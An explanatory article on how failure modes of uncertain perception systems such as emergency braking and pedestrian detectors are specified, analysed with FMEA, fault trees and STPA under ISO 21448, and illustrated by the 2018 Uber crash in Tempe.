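# Failure modes of systems that operate under uncertainty: how they are specified, tested and judged good enough

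## What does failure mean for a system that has to guess?

In safety engineering, a failure mode is a distinct way in which a component or system can fail to do what its task requires. For example, a brake line can leak, a relay can stick, or a program can crash. In such failures, some part departs from its design, and an engineer can detect this by comparing the part with its specification.

Systems that operate under uncertainty can also fail when every part is working correctly. A car that uses a camera to detect pedestrians and a program that checks retinal photographs for disease both start from incomplete, noisy measurements and compute what is probably there. The result is a guess, though not necessarily a careless one. Even the best possible calculation from those measurements will sometimes be wrong.

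A machine can fail by departing from its design or by making a mistake while following it, and two American cases show the difference. The first is a plain malfunction. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) urged owners of certain Volvo hybrid and electric cars to install a software update at once, because without it a car could lose its brakes completely while going downhill. In the second, NHTSA is investigating trucks from Daimler Trucks North America whose automatic braking may "inaccurately identify an object" and stop the truck without warning. The agency counted 347 reports, 24 of them involving a crash or a fire, and upgraded the investigation in October 2025, according to the trade publication The BRAKE Report. The reports are allegations, but in the events they describe, the brakes worked and carried out a command based on a wrong reading of the road. Software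 doesn't distinguish the two cases, since Volvo's remedy is a software update too.

### A car that brakes by itself

The Daimler trucks carry automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. A camera, a radar or both measure the road ahead. Software estimates whether an object is there, how far away it is and how fast the gap is closing, then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If a car is 30 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 15 metres per second, that time is two seconds. The software applies the brakes when the time falls below some limit.

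Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can fail in two ways. In a false positive, the system detects an obstacle that is not there and brakes for nothing. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, lists manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans as things whose radar echoes can be mistaken for an obstacle. The danger is that the car behind will hit the braking car. The driver of the braking car can do nothing to prevent this, and whether the following driver can stop depends on the gap between the vehicles. In a false negative, the system misses a real obstacle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing errors in driving automation, gives the example of a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and does not brake.

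Engineers need better information to reduce both misses and needless stops, because raising the threshold for braking makes needless stops rarer but misses more common. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop (an invented figure), and let p be the probability, given the sensor data, that a car is ahead. Braking then does less expected harm when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p exceeds 1/21, about 5 per cent. Just above that threshold, braking is the right policy even though the road is clear in about 20 cases out of 21.

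The right setting depends partly on what drivers expect. The BRAKE Report (2026) describes a Hyundai recall in which, according to the company's filing, revised software brings the braking time and the distance to the vehicle ahead closer to drivers' expectations.

### From low sun to a collision

ISO developed its 2019 specification into a full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448. It names each step between a circumstance on the road and an injury. For example, a car whose automatic emergency braking (AEB) relies on a single forward camera is driving west on a winter afternoon, and another car is stopped in its lane.

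The low sun is the triggering condition, a circumstance in the world that sets off the problem. It does so only because the system has a weakness, here a camera that cannot capture a very bright sky and a dark car in the same image. ISO (2022) calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, like the camera's. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers wrote down. Perhaps nobody required the camera to work with the sun in the frame. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of specifying too little braking for the situation.

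The camera software now reports an empty lane, so the car does not brake. The hazardous behaviour is the whole vehicle's failure to brake. It leads to harm only if there is something to hit and nobody regains control in time. If the driver looks up and brakes soon enough, the same failure may frighten people but injures no one.

A weakness can therefore have no effect for a long time. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The system works as intended on a straight road, but on a curve the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead too late. Adding a sensor also changes what it takes to cause a failure. If the car with the dazzled camera also has a radar that can detect the stationary vehicle, glare alone no longer leads to a missed stop, because the radar has to miss the vehicle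 too. ISO calls a weakness that causes harm only in combination with others a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

Glare can make a system detect obstacles that aren't there, as well as miss real ones. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) reports tests of robot navigation at three levels of glare. With a baseline method of building the obstacle map, glare put phantom obstacles on the map. Between the lowest and highest levels, the robot's emergency stops rose from 0.12 to 6.84 per 10 metres, and its success rate fell from 100 to 28.6 per cent. The same condition can cause false positives in one design and false negatives in another, so "problems with glare" is too vague a description to test against.

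### Stating the conditions and the remaining risk

A manufacturer can improve the camera, and it can also specify the conditions the function is designed for, such as roads, weather, speed and time of day. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). In the AEB example, the ODD might include dry motorways by day and exclude driving towards the sun when it is below a certain angle.

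The conditions a system is designed to work in, its operational design domain (ODD), need a more precise description than a word like "daylight". *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) deals with a truck that reverses by itself to a loading dock while a fixed camera watches the area behind it. The danger of glare depends on both the camera's direction and the sun's position, so the method adds the sun's position to the ODD. The test scenarios put the sun 6 degrees above the horizon in simulation and 9 degrees above it in a set-up with a scale-model truck.

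A car can still end up outside its operational design domain (ODD) when conditions change. The sun may set during a drive, or the car may come over a hill and leave its stated conditions within a second. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects to safety arguments that end at the boundary of the ODD, because the vehicle also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out at short notice.

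Some risk remains after all such safety measures. Engineers call this residual risk, and define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO's 2019 specification gives an unusually concrete example for automatic emergency braking (AEB). The engineers limit the strength or duration of the braking so that a needless stop does less damage. They then test the known triggers and rule out all but one, a drink can moving across the road. They accept the remaining risk because they assume a can rarely moves in front of a car, but the example includes no count of how often one does. Much practical safety work similarly uses sound reasoning that depends at one point on someone's estimate of how often something happens.

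An acceptance criterion replaces "rarely" with a condition that the residual risk must meet. ISO offers the form "one accident per X km", with X taken from traffic statistics. For AEB, the criterion could be a maximum rate of rear-end collisions caused by needless braking. A validation target is the test result that developers will accept as showing that the criterion is met, for instance no hazardous braking during an endurance run of Y hours.

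A limit on collisions has to be converted into a limit on needless stops, because needless braking causes a rear-end collision only if somebody is driving behind. If one needless stop in ten led to a collision (again an invented figure), a limit of one collision per 100 million kilometres would allow one needless stop per 10 million. ISO permits developers to take the presence of a following vehicle into account in this way, and gives a worked example that derives a test distance for AEB from accident statistics. It adds that braking too hard every time at a particular structure can be unacceptable, even if the fleet as a whole rarely encounters such a structure and the average rate is therefore low.

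### Noise, ignorance and the open road

When the camera in the example reports an empty lane, the error can have either of two origins, and they call for different remedies.

One cause of failure is noise. Suppose the sun has saturated a patch of the image, so that the pixels have the same value whether or not a car is there, and that a car is present in 30 per cent of such images. The most accurate possible rule is to always answer "no car", which is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. More training images of the same kind cannot remove it, but a different measurement may. Radar can supply the missing information, and so can the next few camera frames, although at 100 kilometres per hour the vehicle travels about 14 metres during a half-second wait.

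The other origin is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. The image may clearly show an overturned lorry, but the developers may have trained the detector only on upright ones. More data does help here, if someone thinks to collect pictures of overturned lorries. Glare usually involves both kinds of uncertainty. Training on images with partial glare will improve a detector until the only remaining uncertainty comes from the saturated patches.

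Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, follow earlier work by Burton and Herd in tracing uncertainty to a complex and only partly known environment, to observations limited by noise, resolution and field of view, and to a system complicated enough to behave in ways its makers don't expect. They focus on the environment. An automated vehicle works in an "open context", meaning that its developers cannot foresee every situation it will meet. A chess program can be given every legal move, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a street, such as a mattress falling off a van. Nolte and colleagues argue that machine learning does not cause this difficulty, since a braking system made entirely of hand-written rules would have the same problem. They conclude that developers can reduce residual risk but never eliminate it.

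ISO's 2019 specification sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. Engineers can work directly on the known unsafe scenarios. If they find that low sun hides a stationary car, for example, they can change the camera, add a radar or restrict the function. They first have to discover the unknown unsafe scenarios, and the aim is only to shrink that area as far as an acceptable effort allows, which is probably all anyone could honestly aim for. Nobody can measure the remaining area directly, so any figure for its size is inferred from the scenarios found so far.

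### Why road vehicles needed a second standard

Until 2019 the car industry's main safety standard for electronics covered little of this. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts a general industrial standard to road vehicles. Its current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The malfunctions may be random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip, or systematic ones, such as a programming error in every copy of the product. The 2011 text published by BSI, the British standards body, excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope. ISO 26262 therefore rests on the assumption that a function is safe if it works as intended. That assumption fails when an AEB system mistakes a road sign for a car even though no component is faulty.

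*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, as inward-looking because it concerns the vehicle's own components. ISO 21448 is outward-looking and covers the limits of sensors and the decisions that rely on them. The 2019 specification dealt mainly with driver assistance. The 2022 standard extends to all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on the period after customers start using the function. The table shows how the work divides for AEB, following the overview in ISO's text.

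| Cause of the hazard | AEB example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the electronics or software | A short circuit in the controller sets off the brakes | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency, including that of a machine-learning algorithm | The camera misses a stationary car in low sun | ISO 21448 |
| Foreseeable misuse | The driver relies on AEB and stops watching the road | Both |
| Surroundings of the vehicle | Weather or electromagnetic interference disturbs a sensor | Both, with more specific standards |
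| Attack on the vehicle's security | An intruder sends false braking commands | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The distinction between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is less firm than the table makes it look. ISO concedes that one could treat a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, but justifies a separate standard on the grounds that the two need different remedies. Engineers look for programming errors by checking the program against its specification. That check doesn't help when the specification is incomplete, or when the program meets it but glare from the sun impairs a sensor.

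ISO 21448 specifies what a developer should consider, in what order, and what to document, but not which values to use. Its examples give the accident rate as one per X kilometres and the length of the endurance run as Y hours, and the developer of the braking system has to replace the letters with numbers. Before that, the developer has to decide which failures to name, although no list of them can be complete. The developer must then decide how much testing is enough for failures that may almost never occur, and how much risk other people on the road should have to accept.

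## How are failure modes found and written down?

Engineers look for a system's failure modes on paper before they test it. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts, fault tree analysis starts from the accident, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that one part of the system gives another. A pedestrian detector in a car can illustrate all three methods. The detector is a neural network that marks each person in the camera image with a box and a label. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next and predicts where each person is going, and a planner decides whether to brake.

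### Starting from the parts

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take one component at a time, write down each way its output could be wrong, and work out what the whole system would then do. They go through a fixed set of guide words rather than relying on whatever comes to mind. For a detector, most of these words come from published lists of errors. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) lists false positives, false negatives, long computation times, wrong sizes or locations, and unreliable confidence estimates. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) adds wrong velocities. The test scenarios in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) include "flickering" detection, in which the system repeatedly finds and loses a pedestrian crossing the road.

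A table for the pedestrian detector might begin like this, with invented entries:

| Guide word | Output | Possible cause | Effect on the car | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | No box around a person on the road | Dark clothes at night, rare in the training images | No braking | More night images; a second type of sensor |
| False | A box where nobody is standing | A life-size poster on a bus | Needless hard braking | Check the box against measured distances |
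| Late | A correct box, half a second late | A crowded scene overloads the computer | At 50 km/h, braking starts 7 metres too late | A time limit for each image |
| Misplaced | A box two metres to one side | A knock has moved the camera | The planner places the person on the pavement | Regular calibration checks |
| Misclassified | The label "bicycle" | The person is pushing a bicycle | The tracker predicts movement along the lane, not across it | Predict from observed movement too |
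| Flickering | A box that comes and goes | Railings hide part of the person | The tracker never obtains a steady speed | Keep the track through short gaps |

The effects column is hard to fill in because an error in the detector does not always cause the car to fail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. A single miss is harmless in that design, so an entry for missed detections needs to include how long they last, and it may also need to include the distance to the object. *The missing link* (2021) defines error patterns that engineers can count, such as every image in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres of the car.

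The guide words also overlap. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that if the detector puts a person far from her true position, the error can count as both a false positive and a false negative. An analyst who adds up the rows has to avoid counting it twice.

FMEA works well for finding the ways in which a single output can be wrong, and it forces engineers to consider dull cases such as a late answer. It works less well for recording the causes of failures in a learned component. An engineer can open a failed relay and find the burnt contact, but the cause entered for a neural network is often something like "lack of generalisation". *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists this as one of the insufficiencies in its FMEA-style table for a pedestrian detector. The phrase means that the network does worse on images unlike those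 it learned from, but it doesn't specify which images it will do worse on. The paper gives more specific remedies. For example, if filters after the detector remove most false positives, designers can tune the detector to miss fewer people.

### Starting from the accident

In FMEA, analysts consider one failure at a time, but many accidents happen only when several failures combine. To build a fault tree, the analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and writes its possible causes underneath. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, such as the planning software crashing and the car failing to detect the person. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together. If the car has a camera and a radar and either can trigger the brakes, "person not detected" occurs only when both miss the person.

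An analyst can use the gates to calculate how often a failure will occur. Suppose that the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar 1 in 100 (invented figures). If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 100,000. Now suppose that one encounter in 100 happens in heavy rain, when the camera misses 5 per cent of people and the radar 50 per cent, and that in other weather they miss 0.05 and 0.5 per cent. Each sensor's overall miss rate is almost unchanged. But even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors now miss the same pedestrian about 1 time in 4,000, which is 25 times as often as in the first calculation. Nearly all of that risk comes from the rain, so a tree that omits rain as a shared cause will make the second sensor look far more useful than it is.

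*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) puts a trained sign detector into a fault tree whose top event is a malfunctioning proximity alert. The detector contributes two mutually exclusive events, confirming a sign that isn't there and failing to confirm one that is. Random hardware failures have a separate entry, because the detector's errors come from insufficient performance. Engineers can often treat a chip's failure rate as a fixed property of the chip, but a detector's miss rate also depends on the exposure distribution (how often the car meets rain, darkness or people pushing bicycles), so a rate measured in one city may be wrong in another.

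### Starting from the commands

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for accidents that can happen without any part breaking. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) directs engineers to look for unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps: identify the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, work out why they might occur, and derive safety requirements. The control structure is a diagram of who commands what and who receives which feedback. In the example, the planner commands the brakes and receives information about the road through the detector and tracker.

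Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. Braking hard is right when a child runs into the road but dangerous when the road is clear and a lorry is close behind. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations to consider for every command. The examples below show how they could apply to the planner's command to brake.

| Situation | Unsafe control action |
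|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner does not brake while a person is crossing ahead |
| Provided, and causes a hazard | The planner brakes hard for a poster with a lorry close behind |
| Wrong time or order | The planner brakes only after waiting to confirm that the person is real |
| Wrong duration | The planner releases the brakes when the detector briefly loses the person |

The analyst looks for causes only in the next step, in the form of loss scenarios. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) separates scenarios in which the controller issues an unsafe command from those in which a good command does not have its intended effect, as when the planner brakes in time but the road is icy.

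Suppose the detector finds a person in every image but occasionally changes the label it assigns, within the error rate its specification permits. By design, the tracker starts a new track for each new label, and the planner ignores objects with no known direction of travel. The car then does not slow down, even though every part meets its specification. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives losses like this one, where every component in the control loop operates properly, as a reason to use the method. An FMEA of the detector alone could easily record the changing label as a minor error.

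STPA also has limits. It is a worst-case method and does not estimate how often a scenario will occur. When an analysis finds that "the detector misses the person", engineers still have to discover in which images this happens. *RL-STPA* adds that the steps fit engineered components better than they fit a controller that has learned its behaviour by trial and error. Such a controller has no written rules for the analyst to read, so someone has to reinterpret the steps for it. Despite these limits, ISO included an annex on STPA in its 2021 draft of ISO 21448, and the engineering association SAE International published an STPA standard, J3307, in 2025.

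### From weaknesses to scenarios

The rows of these tables still need conditions under which someone can test them. ISO 21448 provides these by linking each functional insufficiency to one or more triggering conditions. ISO calls a weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency until engineers have established that it can lead to hazardous behaviour. An analyst can start with a known weakness and look for triggers, or start with a known trigger and look for weaknesses. For example, if a detector learned mainly from images of standing adults, the analyst might look for triggers such as a person crouching to pick something up. ISO's own examples of triggers include a user who opens a door and so blocks a sensor's view. The standard also counts foreseeable misuse as a trigger, such as a driver believing that a function is on when it is off.

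The resulting scenarios belong to the standard's four areas, shown here for the pedestrian detector:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult on a marked crossing in daylight, whom the car detects in every test | Area 2: a person in dark clothes on an unlit road, whom the detector has missed in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: situations nobody has considered, which the car would handle anyway | Area 3: situations nobody has considered, which the car would handle badly |

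No developer can give a current example of Area 3 from its own system, because describing a scenario makes it known and moves it to the top row. For Area 2, engineers following the draft standard check the sensors, the planning algorithm and the actuators separately, then the integrated system. Whether a scenario counts as known depends on whose knowledge is counted, since a test driver may have met a situation many times without the people who write the planner hearing of it.

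### Adapting the methods to neural networks

Recent proposals try to fix particular weaknesses in the older methods. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) tries to fix the vague column of causes. An analyst first draws a "state tree" of everything that could affect the measurement, sorted into self, environment and target (SET). For the pedestrian detector, self includes the camera's exposure time and any reflective parts of the car; environment includes fog, street lamps and the sun; and target includes the person's clothing and posture.

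A "factor tree" then shows how these sources combine. Glare, for instance, needs both sunlight from the environment and the car's own camera, and it hides the target. Finally, the analyst fits a statistical model that predicts the probability of detection from the states. Williams recommends combining the framework with FMEA. An FMEA entry that might otherwise have read "bad weather" could then read "detection probability drops to 90% in heavy rain" (Williams's illustration of a result). The paper contains no experiment, so it is unclear whether teams who draw the trees find more causes than teams who don't. The statistical model also needs data from the conditions it describes, and those may be the conditions in which data is scarcest.

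Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start from the network's general limitations instead. For each of five limitations (lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness), they ask what accident it could cause and how an attacker could exploit it. For example, a slow network might make a car brake late in ordinary traffic, and an attacker might use flickering lights to slow the network down. They rate a sticker that makes a network mistake a vehicle for empty road as high impact and medium feasibility, which gives a high risk. They rate the risk of delayed outputs lower and accept it, with monitoring.

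Listing accidents and attacks side by side is useful because the same countermeasure may work against both. The risk ratings are less certain than they look in the tables. Pavlitska and her co-authors say they assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts, and they considered only perception by camera. Their list of limitations is a good prompt for filling in an FMEA, but a developer can't use it to determine which row matters most in a particular car.

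Ratings of this kind also decide which components receive a close analysis. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C), where a higher C means the event is harder for people to control. When all three ratings are at least 1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives the strictest safety level, D, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower totals give QM (quality management), which developers often take to mean that the component has no bearing on safety.

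Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm dispute that reading in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They describe a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the function, and the driver accepts. An incorrect trajectory could then take the car out of its lane and into another vehicle. They rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of 6, which means QM. ISO 21448 has no such exemption for rare events and calls for an assessment of the residual risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero.

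Abbaspour and colleagues are right that a QM rating does not mean a function is harmless. Their example doesn't establish that the risk is too high, because they assume for the sake of discussion that it exceeds the acceptance criterion. A team that measured the exposure might find it low enough to accept. Their case is stronger on another point: the QM rating partly depends on the driver supervising the system, and a function that encourages drivers to let go of the wheel makes that supervision less reliable.

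### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's developmental automated driving system (ADS), and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system had reported no faults during the trip. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

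| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
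| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal assigned to its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, would normally have the goal of travelling along it. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so each change left it with no earlier positions from which to predict the woman's path. When a class lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move along the lane like traffic. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

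A correct label would have helped less than one might expect, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. Unless it kept detecting them as pedestrians and measured their speed, it could not predict that they would cross. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. Uber also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and how quickly braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. If braking within those limits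 could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake fully to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles (63 kilometres) per hour.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the earlier errors mattered more than the delay. If the car had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit the woman at more than 30 miles per hour, because the braking force would have taken over a second to build up. The car could have stopped in time within the same limits if it had begun to brake 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled her a bicycle and predicted that she would stay where she was.

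The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In a fault tree, that decision removes a branch from an AND gate, so a fatal outcome requires only that the ADS and the operator fail together. An operator who has watched the system drive well for hours is likely to watch it less closely.

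An analysis beforehand could have identified most of what went wrong. Tracing the effects of the guide words "misclassified" and "flickering" through to the tracker leads to the discarded positions. Listing the ways a braking command can be unsafe leads to "too late", and from there to the deliberate delay. The missing goal for people outside crossings is an insufficiency of specification, and a person crossing mid-block is its triggering condition. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, and probably nobody would have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but an analyst only needed to notice that labels can change and ask what the software does when they do.

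After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, and removed the delay. Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new version and reported that the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and because the new version also contained other changes, the result doesn't isolate the effect of either repair.

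### What nobody thought to write down

All of these methods depend on people to write down what could go wrong, and a common objection is that people can only list what they can imagine. Guide words help them list the kinds of wrong output, but not the circumstances in which it occurs. A team may write "missed" without ever thinking of a person in a wheelchair chasing a duck. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) observes that an analyst can always add an "unknown failure mode" to the list. This makes the list formally complete and may remind designers to provide a fallback, but it doesn't describe anything a tester could test.

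The usual reply is that data from the road can reveal failures that analysts did not imagine. Developers can search driving logs, crash reports and near misses for events that fit no existing row of the table, a practice known as incident mining. The complaints about Daimler's trucks show how such records can reveal a pattern of needless braking that should be investigated.

The Tempe records support this reply only in part. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. A team that studied only these incidents would have learned a lot about rear-end collisions but nothing about people crossing the road. The evidence about pedestrians was in uneventful trips. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.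 Its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing mid-block, and the company trained operators to deal with jaywalkers.

Field data therefore has to include ordinary encounters as well as accidents, and someone has to compare them with what the software assumes. Uber's operators could tag unusual events on a tablet with one or two taps, but these tags capture only what a person notices and finds odd. A jaywalker who crosses safely may seem too ordinary to report. Developers can supplement the logs with automated searches in simulation and with statistical estimates of how many failure modes remain unseen, but Uber's own operators already knew about the scenario that was missing in Tempe.

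## When does a perception error count as a failure?

A pedestrian detector in a moving car makes many judgements every second, and some are wrong. It may miss a man on a balcony, draw the box around a parked van half a metre too wide, or lose a cyclist for one frame behind a lamp post. None of these errors changes how the car drives, but missing a child who has stepped off the kerb can kill her. Before developers can say a detector has failed, they have to decide which errors it may make and how often.

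The usual measure is average accuracy, the share of right answers over a large set of test images. It makes a poor requirement because missing a man on a balcony counts the same as missing a child on the road. It also hides failures on rare events. Suppose emergency-braking software checks the road a million times and a collision is close in ten of those checks. Software that never reports danger would miss all ten and still be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

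*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* gives some idea of how many errors are harmless. Only 24 of its 100 simulated scenarios ended in a collision, although each contained at least one perception failure, such as a missing car, a ghost obstacle or a wrong speed. The researchers designed the scenarios by hand, so the figure doesn't show how often errors cause crashes on real roads.

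### The threshold for acting

The 5 per cent threshold for braking worked out earlier assumed that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop. The same reasoning gives a threshold for any ratio of costs. Let p be the probability of danger given the sensor data, C_FP the cost of a needless stop and C_FN the cost of failing to brake for a real danger. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of braking is then (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not braking is p × C_FN. Braking is the cheaper choice when

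p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The probability threshold for stopping depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a needless stop, so neither harm has to be measured in absolute terms. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Suppose the software in the example has a detector that catches 99 per cent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of safe checks. Over a million checks, it raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Because danger is so rare, the probability of danger after an alarm is only about 1 per cent. The table counts a needless stop as one unit of harm.

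| Policy | Needless stops | Missed dangers | Total harm if a miss counts 20 | Total harm if a miss counts 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 0 | 10 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Brake at every alarm | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,002 | 1,100 |

With a ratio of 20, the car does less harm if it ignores this detector. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would make the alarms worth acting on, because the probability of danger after an alarm would rise to about 9 per cent, which is above the threshold. The same detector can therefore be adequate on a road where emergencies are common but do more harm than good on one where they are rare.

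The assumption that correct decisions cause no harm is convenient but not quite true. An emergency stop for a real obstacle can injure a passenger, and late braking may only reduce the force of the impact. In the formula, C_FN should stand for the harm that acting would prevent. If acting can no longer prevent any harm, it isn't justified, however probable the danger is.

### Errors that repeat

How much a system can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second alarm depends on whether false alarms in successive checks are independent. If they were, two false alarms in a row would occur in one safe check per million, and the probability of danger after a double alarm would be about 91 per cent. But a life-size poster that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next, in which case the second alarm adds almost no information.

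Two detectors with the same average accuracy per frame can differ greatly in how likely they are to miss a pedestrian entirely. Suppose each misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames, and the car has ten frames in which to detect her. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all ten is 0.01 to the power of ten, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses her in every frame or in none, the chance is 1 in 100.

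Real detectors are somewhere in between, and a few hard cases are enough to invalidate the first calculation. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 wears clothes that match the background, and the detector misses these pedestrians in 90 per cent of frames. It does slightly better than before on everyone else, so its overall miss rate is still 1 per cent. It now misses about one in 570 pedestrians in all ten frames.

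*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that an aircraft can estimate another's bearing from its radio replies, but that the errors in these estimates are correlated over time. Averaging several readings therefore removes less of the error than it would if the errors were independent.

Claims of redundancy depend on the same arithmetic. If two sensors each miss with probability p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Suppose each sensor misses 1 person in 1,000. With no correlation, both miss 1 in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, both miss about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times as many. For sensors that each miss 1 in 100, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate about elevenfold. A small correlation therefore raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the sensors are better. A developer's claim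 of "one in a million" for the first pair is right within a factor of two only if the correlation is below about 0.001.

Rain can cause correlated errors, as in the earlier fault tree. Two neural networks trained on the same images may also fail on the same inputs, even if they run on separate computers.

Redundancy also depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of safe checks, with independent errors:

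| Rule for braking | Dangers missed | False alarms in safe checks |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both must agree | 2% | 0.0001% |

The first rule doubles the false alarms and the second doubles the misses. A second sensor can be worth having under either rule, but having two sensors isn't enough to show that the car is safe.

### Writing a requirement for a component

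One way to set a requirement is to work backwards from what the planner needs. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and must stop 2 metres short of a person who comes into view 30 metres ahead. Braking takes 16 metres, which leaves 12 metres, or 0.86 seconds, before the car must start to slow. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, the detector has a little over half a second. At ten frames per second, it must report the person within five frames.

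This requirement allows four misses in a row and limits longer runs, which an average cannot do. It also sets a tolerance for distance error, because overestimating the distance by more than 2 metres would use up the safety margin. It leaves out the height of the box because the planner doesn't use it. A full version would also state the conditions in which it applies, as Williams proposes doing with a detection probability for heavy rain.

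Such a requirement holds for only one planner. If another team limits braking to 4 metres per second squared for comfort, stopping takes 24 metres, which leaves less than 0.3 seconds for detecting the obstacle and engaging the brakes. The brakes alone take that long to engage, so no detector could be fast enough.
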